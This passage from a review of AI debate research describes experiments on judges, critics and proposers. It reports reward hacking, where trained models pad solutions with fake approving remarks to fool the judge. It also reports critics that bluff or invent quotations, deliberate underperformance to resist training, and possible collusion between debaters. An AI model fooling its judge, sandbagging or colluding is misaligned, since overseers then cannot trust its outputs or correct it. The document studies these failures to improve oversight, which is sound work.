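| Code, larger Qwen | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 | +14.3 |
| Code, gpt-oss | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Code, smaller Qwen | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Mathematics, larger Qwen | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 | +6.3 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 | +5.8 |
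| Mathematics, smaller Qwen | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 | +2.3 (not significant) |

Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight pairings. (The post reports two pairings without an effect, but its figures show three.) In the three successful pairings on code and logic, nearly all of the gain came from fewer false acceptances. These fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all answers for the larger Qwen pair, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Claude, while false alarms barely changed. Reducing false acceptances is more useful than reducing false alarms if the verdicts will later serve as training rewards, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to produce more like it.

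The logic puzzles show why consultancy is so prone to false acceptance. When the judge saw only the answer, it often inferred a slightly wrong rule and rejected a correct grid. The proposer's explanation prevented most of these false alarms, which fell from 21.0% to 2.5% of answers in the Claude pairing. But a good explanation of a wrong grid is persuasive too, and false acceptances in the same pairing rose from 16.0% to 27.7%.

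A developer can also skip the debate and show the judge only the answer, so that baseline matters too. In mathematics, it worked better than consultancy for all three pairs. The gpt-oss gain in mathematics disappears in this comparison, with 0.746 for full debate and 0.750 for the answer alone. Debate there only undid the harm of letting the proposer argue unopposed. The other four gains remain when debate is compared with showing the answer alone.

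The mathematics scores are also the hardest to interpret, because the judge rules only on the final answer. In the first version of the post, Elasky and colleagues noted that models kept reaching correct answers through nonsensical steps, even on problems only a few months old. A critic that finds a real flaw in such a solution is marked wrong for objecting.

The size of the headline result on code also depends on the judge's instructions. Elasky and colleagues told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to build its own check. When they removed those instructions, debate's lead over consultancy for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 points of macro-F1 to 7.3. When they kept the instructions but used the 122B model as the judge too, the lead fell to 3.3 points. With both changes it was 1.9 points, which could be chance. The debate score stayed between 0.833 and 0.847 throughout,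 so the lead shrank mainly because the consultancy score rose. About half of the original lead therefore came from a prompt that made this judge worse at working without a critic. But the simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores on code in all four formats, partly because that judge returned more malformed verdicts.

Extra text or computing time doesn't explain the gain. When the researchers gave the Qwen judges two independent consultants instead of one, the larger pair's score on code did not change significantly, and the smaller pair's fell by almost six points.

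### An earlier failure

These results look better than those that two of the researchers, Elasky and Nakasako, published in February 2026 in *Inference-time Generative Debates on Coding and Reasoning Tasks*. That study used weaker models, and debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in one. In the worst case, two copies of GPT-5-mini each wrote a program and then argued about both programs before a judge, GPT-5-nano. The judge accepted 90% of the faulty programs after these debates, compared with 39% after two consultancies and 30% when it saw only the programs. When both programs were wrong, the judge tended to infer from the dispute that one of them must be right.

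The team later dropped the format with two proposers, which gave the debaters little reason to engage with each other, since each won or lost on its own answer. The preprint also attributes much of the failure to the benchmark, BigCodeBench. The researchers reviewed its 1,140 tasks and flagged problems with the specification or the tests in 646. In one task, the specification said that date ranges included both the first and last days, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote ten and the judge accepted, so all three were marked wrong. It is unclear how much of the February failure this explains, because that study already used a partly repaired version of the benchmark.

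### When a critique helps

Every debater in the preprint was better at checking solutions than at finding them, which is a common reason to expect a critic to help. The debaters solved 60% to 74% of the problems but correctly classified finished solutions as right or wrong 76% to 91% of the time. Yet the critique helped only three of the five pairings.

The three successful pairings differed from the other two in that the critic was better at classifying answers than the judge was when it had only the answer. For gpt-oss on code, the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and for the smaller Qwen pair the two were level, so the critic's input could not help the judge. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can easily test this one on a small set of answers already known to be right or wrong.

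The judge also has to act on the critique. One programming problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a target s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which comes from a star, where every other node is attached directly to the root. The proposer's program rejected a target only if it was below n. When the larger Qwen pair's judge worked alone, it reran the sample inputs, tried one trivial case, drew up a table of ticks and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic brought up the star. The judge then derived the bound itself and tried n = 3 and s = 3, where the smallest possible total is 5. The program did not reject this impossible target, and the judge rejected the program.

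In a similar case, the gpt-oss judge accepted a faulty program despite a correct objection from the critic. The program gave the right result for every n from 1 upwards but printed 4 for n = 0, where the answer is 1. The critic pointed to n = 0. The judge then wrote out a table stating that the code handled n = 0 separately and printed 1, although the code has no such line, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. Running the program once with n = 0 would have shown the error, but the judge could not run code in these experiments.

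Judges invented bugs too. In one debate, the proposer and the critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the larger Qwen pair's judge overruled them, citing an error in a line that the program could never reach under the conditions the judge described.

### Checking the critic or following it

In the June version of the post, the judge was much less accurate when the critic was wrong. Recall is the share of answers of a given kind that the judge labels correctly, and a coin toss would give 0.5. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic had assessed the answer correctly and 0.466 when the critic had got it wrong. Recall also fell for the other two pairs in this analysis, from 0.903 to 0.564 for gpt-oss and from 0.775 to 0.522 for the smaller Qwen models. Elasky and colleagues concluded that much of debate's benefit probably comes from the critic's better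 judgement and that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping", even though they had told it to check both sides for itself.

The drop doesn't prove this, because critics make more mistakes on hard problems, where a judge that ignored the critic would also do worse. A judge that copied the critic's every verdict would have a recall of zero whenever the critic was wrong, but this one still got almost half of those cases right. Comparing the judge's verdicts on the same hard answers with and without the critique would separate the two explanations.

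The error rates in the preprint do point the same way, however. On code, the larger Qwen critic misjudged 10.7% of the proposer's answers, and the judge that read the full debate misjudged 12.1%. Using the critic's verdict without a judge would have been slightly more accurate and taken less computation. On the logic puzzles, the judge misjudged slightly fewer answers than the critic (8.3% versus 9.1% for Gemini, and 19.3% versus 21.9% for Claude), but with about 120 puzzles per pair, those differences amount to one puzzle and about three.

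Other evidence in the preprint seems to contradict the rubber-stamp explanation. The researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge had done some in at least 94% of its correct verdicts in every format. In the gpt-oss pair on code, the figure was 82% with consultancy but 31% with full debate, perhaps because the judge left the checking to the critic.

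The two findings can both be true. The 94% covers only correct verdicts, and no person verified Claude's labels. More importantly, a judge can do its own arithmetic on an example that somebody else chose. Such a judge will confirm a good critic's objection but miss any error the critic missed. In 35% to 70% of the false acceptances on code, the judge tried only inputs that the proposer or the critic had supplied. In at least 89% of the false acceptances on logic, it checked the answer against the proposer's rule instead of against the puzzle.

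### Three objections

Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiments with human debaters, questioned the use of macro-F1 in a comment under the post. Judges tend to score higher on this measure if they divide their verdicts evenly. If half of all answers are right, a judge that accepts half of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one that accepts 90% at random has about 0.40, although it is no worse at telling right from wrong. Judges accept more answers under consultancy than under debate, so debate might look better for that reason alone.

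Elasky and colleagues agreed that this was a gap in their analysis and recalculated. On code, the larger Qwen pair's judge accepted 79.0% of answers after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Random judges with those acceptance rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, about one point apart, whereas the actual scores were 14 points apart. The researchers also computed Youden's J, the score that the BOBA experiment used for its code reviewers, on which any random judge gets zero. Debate was significantly better than consultancy on J in all five successful pairings. Its plain accuracy was also higher, by 2.5 to 10.9 points. The weakness in the measure is real, but it doesn't overturn the results.

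Michael's other objection, that a critic free to agree isn't an adversary, is harder to answer. He described the set-up as "a scaffolded grader" rather than a debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted the description "non-adversarial". They had given the critic a free choice on the advice of Zachary Kenton, who led the 2024 study of weak judges and thought this made the fairest comparison with a consultant who also has a free choice. They also proposed rewards for training the proposer and critic together. If the two disagree, one gains and the other loses. If they agree, neither gains, and both lose if they are wrong.

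This critic raised a false objection to only 3.5% of the larger Qwen proposer's programs. A critic that had to oppose every answer would have attacked all of the working programs, about 74% of the total, and the judge would have had to reject each attack. Following the critic is fairly safe when the critic is trying to be right, but a judge that always followed a critic trying to win would reject every working program. The 2018 proposal relies on debaters who are trying to win, so these results provide little evidence about whether it would work with judges like these.

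Another commenter pointed out that every pairing used models from a single family. A judge may find it easier to follow arguments from a model in its own family, which would make debate look more effective than it is. It may also miss the same errors as the critic, which would limit what debate can catch. The researchers thought the second effect more likely and promised cross-family tests within days, but the May 2026 preprint contains none.

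*debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026), from the research group Arcadia Alignment, offers partial evidence. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both proposer and critic, with judges from other developers, including Qwen, DeepSeek and Google's Gemma. Adding a critic generally improved results there too, so the benefit doesn't require the judge and critic to come from the same model family. But the study did not test a critic from a different family than the proposer.

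### What rebuttals contribute

The exchange of replies made almost no difference in these tests, although the original theory relies on it to expose lies. Elasky and colleagues compared full debates with the same debates cut off after the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairings on code and logic, the judge reached the same verdict with both versions 94% to 99% of the time. Among 976 programs from the larger Qwen pair, the rebuttals turned 14 acceptances into rejections and 22 rejections into acceptances. They also increased the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) from about 31,000 to 60,000 per problem.

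For the smaller Qwen pair on code, the rebuttals changed the judge's verdict from rejection to acceptance 104 times and from acceptance to rejection 28 times, without significantly improving accuracy. In mathematics, the same pair's macro-F1 was five points lower with rebuttals than without them.

One reason may be that the debaters used later turns badly. In one debate about a working program, the critic simulated the code by hand and left out a line that updates a counter. The proposer pointed out the omission, but the critic repeated the faulty simulation. Nobody had trained these models to debate, and models that had learned from lost debates might reply more usefully.

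The result also applies only to judging answers that already exist. Once a developer selects or trains a model on the judge's verdicts, the proposer's answers shift towards whatever the judge scores highly, including mistakes it doesn't detect. Arcadia Alignment imitated this pressure by generating 50 solutions to each problem and favouring those the judge scored highest. On code, stronger selection without a critic raised the judge's scores but lowered the share of solutions that worked. Adding a critic removed that effect, and a round of rebuttals improved accuracy further on code and on an older set of ARC puzzles. But rebuttals made results worse on formal proofs in the language Lean. The main experiment covered only 28 problems, and its judge had to answer without reasoning first. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that in actual training runs, an extra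 rebuttal turn helped more when the judge was weaker.

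## Training a model against a critic: Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment

The tests in the last section covered only finished answers, but the 2018 proposal would use the judge's verdicts as training rewards. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Zachary Kenton, Lili Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, August 2026) tests this on competition mathematics.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model attempts a task, an AI judge scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers want AI judges for work that no test can score and for attempts that run to millions of tokens, which people can't read. The DeepMind team expects companies to use each generation of models to judge the next, so the judge will often be weaker than the model in training, and the model tends to learn whatever fools the judge. In a post accompanying *Debate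 Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team adds that a coding agent rewarded for tampering with its tests could learn more generally that the ends justify the means.

### An earlier success on reading questions

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate reading questions from the QuALITY dataset. They told each debater which answer to defend. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, couldn't see the story the question was about. At each turn the model wrote two versions of its speech. The researchers played the debate out from both and trained the model to prefer whichever version left the judge more confident in the model's answer.

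As the debaters improved, the judge became about four percentage points more accurate. Training consultants to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no such gain. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had before training, while the trained consultant quoted less and mostly repeated itself.

But the debaters' replies to each other seemed to contribute little. When the judge read speeches by two consultants who hadn't seen each other's, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for debate. Debates with a single turn, which left no chance to reply, worked as well as debates with two. Because the researchers assigned the answers, training could improve only the arguments.

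### One round of training

In the DeepMind experiment, the proposer has to find the answer itself. A single model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash plays both the proposer and the critic. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays the same throughout. The judge model itself solved about 67% of the validation problems, which the researchers kept out of training. The proposer starts slightly below that level and soon exceeds it.

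A round goes as follows:

1. The proposer works on the problem in private, then writes a solution for the others to read.
2. The critic reads the solution, also thinks in private, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times, independently, on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The proposer's reward is r, the share of votes in its favour. The critic's reward is 1 − r.

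If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. If a better critique switched two of those votes to the critic, the proposer and the critic would each earn 0.5. Neither the judge nor the training algorithm has the correct answers, which the researchers use only to measure the results.

The algorithm learns from these rewards by comparing different versions of the same turn. It picks a turn at random, keeps the earlier turns fixed, and has the model write several versions of the chosen turn. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the versions that win more votes. About half of each batch trains the model as a proposer and half as a critic.

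After training, the developer keeps only the proposer's first answer, so users see no critique and no judge reviews what they receive. The DeepMind team therefore doesn't mind if the critic lies, as long as the proposer's answers get better. The team compares the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the truth is.

### What the model learned without a critic

For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with the judge alone, without a critic. The reward from the judge kept rising, but accuracy peaked early and then fell. The model had learned to pad its solutions with remarks, written as if by the judge or a critic, declaring the answer sound. It did this in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

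One of these solutions is to a puzzle about a secretary's typing. During the day, a boss puts letters numbered 1 to 9, in order, on top of the secretary's pile, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. How many orders are possible for the afternoon's typing?

The proposer reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can come at any of k + 1 points or not at all, so there are k + 2 possible orders. Adding these over all 128 sets gives 704.

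After reaching 128, the solution continued with the claim that "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob is the paper's name for the critic), described the problem as an "Easy win" and trailed off into repeated phrases about being rewarded. The judge accepted the solution without noticing that its own summary put letter 9 last, whereas the solution put it first.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found the same problem in Qwen3 models trained on an AI judge's verdicts about school mathematics. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Even a strict panel of models from three families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers that training had produced. Zhou had suppressed the models' reasoning, so the gap between approval and correctness may be smaller in normal use.

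### Measuring how badly the judge is fooled

A rising reward is ambiguous, because it can mean better answers or a more gullible judge. The DeepMind team therefore tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right answers that the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers that it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers that it accepts, and FN is the number of right answers that it rejects. As with Youden's J, a perfect judge scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.

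In this invented example, the proposer solves 70 problems out of 100 both early and late in training, but learns in between to impress the judge:

| Stage | Right, accepted (TP) | Right, rejected (FN) | Wrong, accepted (FP) | Wrong, rejected (TN) | Proposer's reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 63 | 7 | 9 | 21 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Late | 69 | 1 | 27 | 3 | 0.96 | 0.20 |

The reward rises by a third although the mathematics does not improve, and the drop in MCC reveals this. MCC also drops when a critic persuades the judge to reject good answers, but in that case the proposer's reward falls. The researchers therefore defined reward hacking as a decline in MCC during training. MCC declined steadily in the runs with the judge alone, but stayed stable for much longer in those with a critic.

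### How much accuracy debate gained

The researchers also trained the model on the true answers, to see how well it could do with a perfect reward. They then compared the highest accuracy that each method reached on the validation problems:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.7263 |
| Judge and critic (debate) | 0.7474 |
| True answers | 0.7730 |

Replacing the true answers with a judge lowers the score from 0.7730 to 0.7263, a drop of 0.0467. Adding the critic raises it to 0.7474, which recovers 0.0211, or about 45% of the drop.

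That percentage is rough because it is one small difference divided by another. If the debate peak were at the lower end of its 95% interval, 0.7369, the share would be 23%. If the peak for the true answers, which comes from a single run, were at the lower end of its interval, 0.7585, the share would be 66%. The paper also gives a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but describes this as overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

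The results after the peak probably matter more than those two percentage points. The table shows each method at its peak, which the researchers could identify only because they had the answers. A developer training a model on open-ended research has no such answers and wouldn't know when to stop. If training runs too long, the model that learned from the judge alone gets worse, while the one that learned from debate stays near its best.

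Some of this stability might come from slower training. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, to a quarter of its usual value, and they used only half of each batch to train the proposer. Both changes would slow hacking as well as learning. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they can't separate the effect of these changes from the effect of the critic.

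Slower training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however. The researchers matched proposers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. Both roles improved at first, but neither improved consistently after about 40% of training, and accuracy had levelled off by then too. There was no clear sign of the cycling raised as a concern in the 2018 paper. Late in training, the proposers still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but they didn't hack the judge the way the baseline models did.

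Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, the model learned to hack the judge even faster. When the proposer had to write in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

### What the critic learned

At first the researchers set no limit on the length of the critic's output. Its critiques grew much longer, and because the judge favoured long text, the critic soon won almost every debate. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed, which makes sense because a proposer that loses whatever it writes gets no information about which of its answers are better. The critic also has a built-in advantage, since it sees the solution before writing, while the proposer has to anticipate every possible attack.

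Limiting critics to between 50 and 150 words prevented the collapse. Critics allowed 150 words still used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated, but accuracy held up. The researchers think critics will probably hack the judge unless something restrains them. They acknowledge that a word limit is a crude restraint, because a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

In one version, the critic was instructed to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. In another, it was instructed to present the strongest possible evidence against the solution. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same under both prompts. The reward outweighed the prompt, because a critic that confirms a correct solution loses the votes. The critic in the last section was free to agree and had no reward for winning, so this one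 is a much closer match to the opponent in the 2018 proposal.

Some of its critiques were valuable. In one debate, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression and gave a value that the expression can't take. The critic explained in a few sentences that, at that value, a certain cubic equation has only one real root, while the problem requires three. The judge checked this and rejected the answer without finding the correct one.

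Other critiques were bluffs. In a problem about logarithms, the proposer correctly found that x must be 64 or 1/4. The critic claimed that the proposer had contradicted itself in the case where one term is zero. The judge worked through that case, found no contradiction and accepted the answer.

In a side experiment, the researchers used the true answers to reward critics for classifying solutions correctly. The critics learned to do this reasonably well, which shows that the model could do more than bluff. But critics improved slowly when the reward depended on leading the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict. Critics seem to learn to exploit a judge's blind spots more easily than they learn to convince it of the truth.

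### Why a rebuttal helped only a weakened judge

The researchers also let the proposer reply to the critique. This did not help with the normal judge, because its verdicts were already reliable. It could usually check a critique for itself, as it did with the logarithms.

They then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, which left it little chance of solving the problems on its own. Against this judge, the critic mostly bluffed, making up quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. A rebuttal could now correct these false claims, and it came from a model that understood the mathematics better than the judge did. MCC held up best with a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone and worst with neither. With the rebuttal, the proposer was nearly as accurate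 as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

This may also explain why rebuttals did so little in the tests of finished answers, where the critics raised few false objections.

A rebuttal can persuade the judge without being a good argument. In one debate before the weakened judge, the critic told the judge to look carefully at a derivative but named no error. The proposer replied that its calculation was "standard and correct" and called the critique "baseless". The calculation was correct, and the judge accepted the answer, but a proposer with a wrong derivative could have written the same reply. In these runs, the proposer also started using capital letters and making accusations against the critic.

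### Whether the critic has to learn too

Debate takes more training steps to reach peak accuracy when both sides learn, and the two roles may interfere with each other because they share one model. Two separate models would need twice the memory. A fixed critic that only follows a prompt would be much simpler.

In preliminary experiments, the DeepMind team found that fixed critics were no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. It concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. In the selection experiment described in the last section, a fixed critic provided almost all the benefit, which led Arcadia Alignment to nearly the opposite conclusion.

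For each solution, Arcadia looked for the critique that lowered the judge's score most, then favoured the solution with the highest remaining score. For example, a wrong solution might score 0.9 before critique and 0.3 after its most damaging critique, while a correct one scores 0.8 and then 0.7. The judge alone would choose the wrong solution, but the full procedure would choose the correct one.

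Choosing the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made little difference overall. In a follow-up, Arcadia found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while searching for the harshest critique added little, except on code when the proposer could reply.

The effect varied between problems. In five of ten programming problems, stronger selection of critiques helped because it favoured those that worked out a counterexample. One of these problems was to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single sample. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases and concluded that they all matched, which left the judge's score at 0.59. In a stronger critique, the critic tried a centre with two neighbours, where the formula gives 6, and the score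 fell to zero. The true value is 5, so this case does disprove the formula, although the critic had miscalculated the value as 4.

The two teams' findings may be compatible, because training can teach a model tricks that work on every problem, such as impersonating the judge. Arcadia acknowledges that selecting among 50 solutions to one problem can't build up such habits. The DeepMind results suggest that what the model learned about scoring well with the judge carried over to new problems better than what it learned about mathematics. The gap between rewards on training problems and on new ones was much smaller when the rewards came from an AI judge than when they came from the true answers, and the contrast grew when the team used only a fifth of the training problems. A model may learn a general trick that gets past a fixed critic, while a critic that is also being trained can adapt.

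Arcadia's method is also limited in scale. Running a single problem with rebuttals took about 52,500 calls to the debating model and cost about $500. Arcadia used only 28 problems, and its debaters had to write without reasoning in private first, so it could easily have missed a small effect of critic training.

### A similar experiment with a worse outcome

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares its results with those of another team that trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time. In that experiment too, the proposer became more accurate during training. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct answers. In a version with more turns, the critic would first agree with the proposer and then attack it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

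Accuracy could rise while the judge got worse because the proposer needs only a reward that is higher, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones. If a judge accepts one right answer in five and one wrong answer in fifty, the proposer loses most debates, but its right answers are still accepted ten times as often as its wrong ones. This stops working when the critic wins so often that the difference disappears, which probably happened in DeepMind's runs without a word limit.

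The DeepMind team attributes the contrast mainly to task difficulty. The other team's model, Qwen3-30B, could already solve and check most of its problems before training. DeepMind believes the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens for this reason, to leave room for improvement. Some of the accuracy gain may therefore have come from the model adapting to that limit. DeepMind used harder problems and more capable models, and trained all of their parameters. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because DeepMind's own critics also took over when they could write at length. The strict word limits therefore probably account for part of the difference.

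In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on the prover-estimator version of debate. They reported misaligned incentives even though they had matched the rewards closely to the theory's assumptions.

### Uncooperative models and tasks without answers

The DeepMind team also ran a test in which it instructed the proposer to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. Early in training the model did so, sometimes clumsily. One solution included the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". But deceiving the judge was harder than solving the problem, and training gradually taught the model to ignore the instruction. With debate, its peak accuracy was close to that of a model with normal instructions. Even when the researchers told both the proposer and the critic to mislead a weakened judge, the proposer's accuracy recovered, although the judge's verdicts were worse.

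The team calls this a relatively mild test, since a prompt is easier to override than a disposition the model has learned. A model could also resist training by deliberately doing badly on certain topics, so that the behaviour the algorithm is supposed to reward never occurs. Brown, Kirch and colleagues have tried to build models that do this during debate training. If the proposer and the critic colluded, neither would give the judge any useful information. The DeepMind team proposes starting debate training early, before the model is misaligned enough to collude.

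The largest gap is between competition mathematics and the tasks for which developers would need debate. A mathematical objection is either right or wrong, and even a weak judge can often check it. Whether an essay is insightful or a research plan is sensible can't be checked in the same way, so a critic that bluffs about algebra could probably bluff more successfully about these questions. The results would also be hard to measure. The team suggests training with small models on such tasks and using a much stronger judge, which takes no part in the training, as a substitute for the true answers.

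## Advocates, a judge and a jury: the D3 system for grading AI answers

The experiments so far used questions with right and wrong answers, but much AI work has no answer key. If two chatbots each write a condolence letter, the best available standard may be which letter people prefer, and developers often ask a single AI judge to predict that preference. In *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2026) replaced the single judge with a system of advocates, a judge and a jury.

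D3 receives a question and two finished answers, and has to pick the one that people preferred. It has three roles, and in the main experiments one OpenAI model, GPT-4-Turbo, played them all:

- **Advocates** each argue for one assigned answer and against the other. Their prompt asks them to be persuasive, not impartial.
- **The judge** scores each side's case from 1 to 20 on six criteria, such as accuracy and relevance, and gives the advocates feedback.
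- **The jurors** read the whole record and vote without consulting each other. Each has a persona, such as a retired ethics professor or a technology entrepreneur.

The judge's scores affect the verdict only if the jury ties, so the jury is in effect the decider. The paper calls the jury optional, but both of its procedures use one.

### One round or several

In the one-round procedure, MORE (Multi-Advocate One-Round Evaluation), three advocates for each answer write their cases in parallel. The model merges the three cases for each answer into one, the judge scores the two merged cases, and the jurors vote. With five jurors, this takes 14 calls to the model: six for the advocates, two for merging, one for the judge and five for the jurors.

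The other procedure, SAMRE (Single-Advocate Multi-Round Evaluation), gives each answer one advocate and up to five rounds. After the first round, the advocates can respond to the judge's feedback and to each other. In simplified form:

```
record = empty
for round = 1 to 5:
    case_1 = advocate_1(question, answers, record)
    case_2 = advocate_2(question, answers, record)
    score_1, score_2, feedback = judge(case_1, case_2)
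    add the cases, scores and feedback to record
    if the score gap has settled or record exceeds the token budget:
        stop debating
each juror reads record and votes
return the answer with more votes (judge's scores break a tie)
```

In 1,200 runs, 58% of the debates ended by the second round. Stopping early saved 40% of the tokens that five full rounds would have used, and forcing the debates to continue changed only 6% of the verdicts. But a settled gap shows only that the judge's assessment has stopped changing, which also happens when the judge is consistently wrong. The token check comes before the jurors start reading, so the budget doesn't cover the tokens they use.

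The jurors aren't fully independent of the judge, because the record includes the judge's scores. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that a score in a model's context pulls the model's judgement towards that score, even if the prompt tells the model to ignore it. One of D3's judge prompts also asks for feedback that will "lead to more divergent scores in future rounds". A growing gap between scores may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the answers.

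### The probability model

Harrasse and colleagues support the design with a model of the gap between the two sides' scores. They treat the gap after round r, written δᵣ, as a random number between 0 and 1. Each round is a trial that succeeds if the gap has grown. After w successes in r rounds, the model gives

δᵣ ~ Beta(α₀ + w, β₀ + r − w)

Beta is a standard family of probability distributions on the numbers from 0 to 1, and α₀ and β₀ represent expectations before the debate. The mean is (α₀ + w) / (α₀ + β₀ + r), and the spread shrinks with more rounds. By the first theorem, if the mean approaches a true gap Δ greater than zero, δᵣ will almost certainly end up close to Δ.

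That follows, but the theorem assumes that the judge's scores converge on the real difference in quality, which is the part that most needs proof. If the judge keeps favouring the worse answer, more rounds only make the error look more certain. The theorem also describes what happens as the number of rounds grows without limit, whereas D3's debates last 2.71 rounds on average.

A more basic problem is that the paper estimates how large the gap is by counting the rounds in which it grew, which is a good way to estimate only how often it grows. Take α₀ = β₀ = 1. If the gap in a debate is 1, 2, 3 and then 4 points out of 120, it grew in every round, so the model's expected gap is 5/6, or 0.83. If the gap is 40, 39, 38 and then 37 points, it grew only in the first round, so the expected gap is 2/6, or 0.33, although the judge sees a far bigger difference between the answers.

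The other main claim is that adding advocates widens the expected gap. It assumes that each side's score is that of its best advocate, and that advocates for the better answer tend to score higher. The proof correctly shows that the better answer stays ahead, but the paper asserts without proof that the better answer gains at least as much from extra advocates as the worse one does.

This can be false, because extra advocates can produce a more flattering defence of a weak answer. Suppose that an advocate for the better answer always scores 90 points, while an advocate for the worse answer scores 90 or 50 with equal probability. With one advocate each, the expected gap is 20 points. With three each, and only the best score counted, the worse answer gets less than 90 only if all three of its advocates score 50. That happens one time in eight, so the expected gap drops to 5 points. D3 also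 merges the three advocates' arguments instead of choosing the best one, so the theorem describes a slightly different system.

### Agreement with people

The evaluation used three datasets: MT-Bench (80 conversations), AlignBench (683 questions about helpfulness, harm and ethics) and AUTO-J (3,436 comparisons from 58 kinds of task). It compared D3 with a single judge; PandaLM, a model trained to grade; PRD, a form of peer review between models; and ChatEval, in which several personas discuss the answers. The table shows how often each system agreed with the human verdict, and how many tokens it used per comparison on MT-Bench.

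| System | MT-Bench | AlignBench | AUTO-J | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.5% | 68.0% | 70.3% | 850 |
| PandaLM | 75.5% | 73.0% | 74.1% | 1,100 |
| PRD | 76.8% | 74.3% | 75.8% | 3,100 |
| ChatEval | 78.2% | 75.1% | 76.5% | 2,800 |
| D3, one round | 85.1% | 82.3% | 83.9% | 3,050 |
| D3, several rounds | 86.3% | 83.5% | 85.2% | 4,650 |

The extra rounds added a little over one point for about half as many tokens again, so the one-round version looks like better value.

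Some of the paper's agreement rates are hard to reconcile with its values for Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance: κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). On MT-Bench, kappa was 0.45 for the single judge and 0.58 for one-round D3. The single judge's figures imply a chance agreement of 50%, and at that level D3's 85.1% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Lopsided verdicts could explain the difference, but the paper doesn't discuss it.

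The token counts also look low. If a single judge needs 850 tokens to read a question and two answers and give a verdict, five jurors who also read a debate would probably need more than 3,050 in total, even without counting the advocates' tokens.

D3 reduced position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, one-round D3 gave the same verdict 94.8% of the time, compared with 81.7% for a single juror without a persona. The paper also claims that D3 reduces self-preference and the bias towards long answers, but gives no figures for either.

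D3's large lead over ChatEval may depend on the model. With Llama-3-70B in every role, one-round D3 agreed with people 73.9% of the time and ChatEval 73.1%, a difference of about one question in the 100-question test.

### The missing comparison

To see which parts of D3 matter, Harrasse and colleagues varied the jury on MT-Bench:

| Jury | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One juror, no persona | 72.5% | 0.45 |
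| One juror with a persona | 74.8% | 0.47 |
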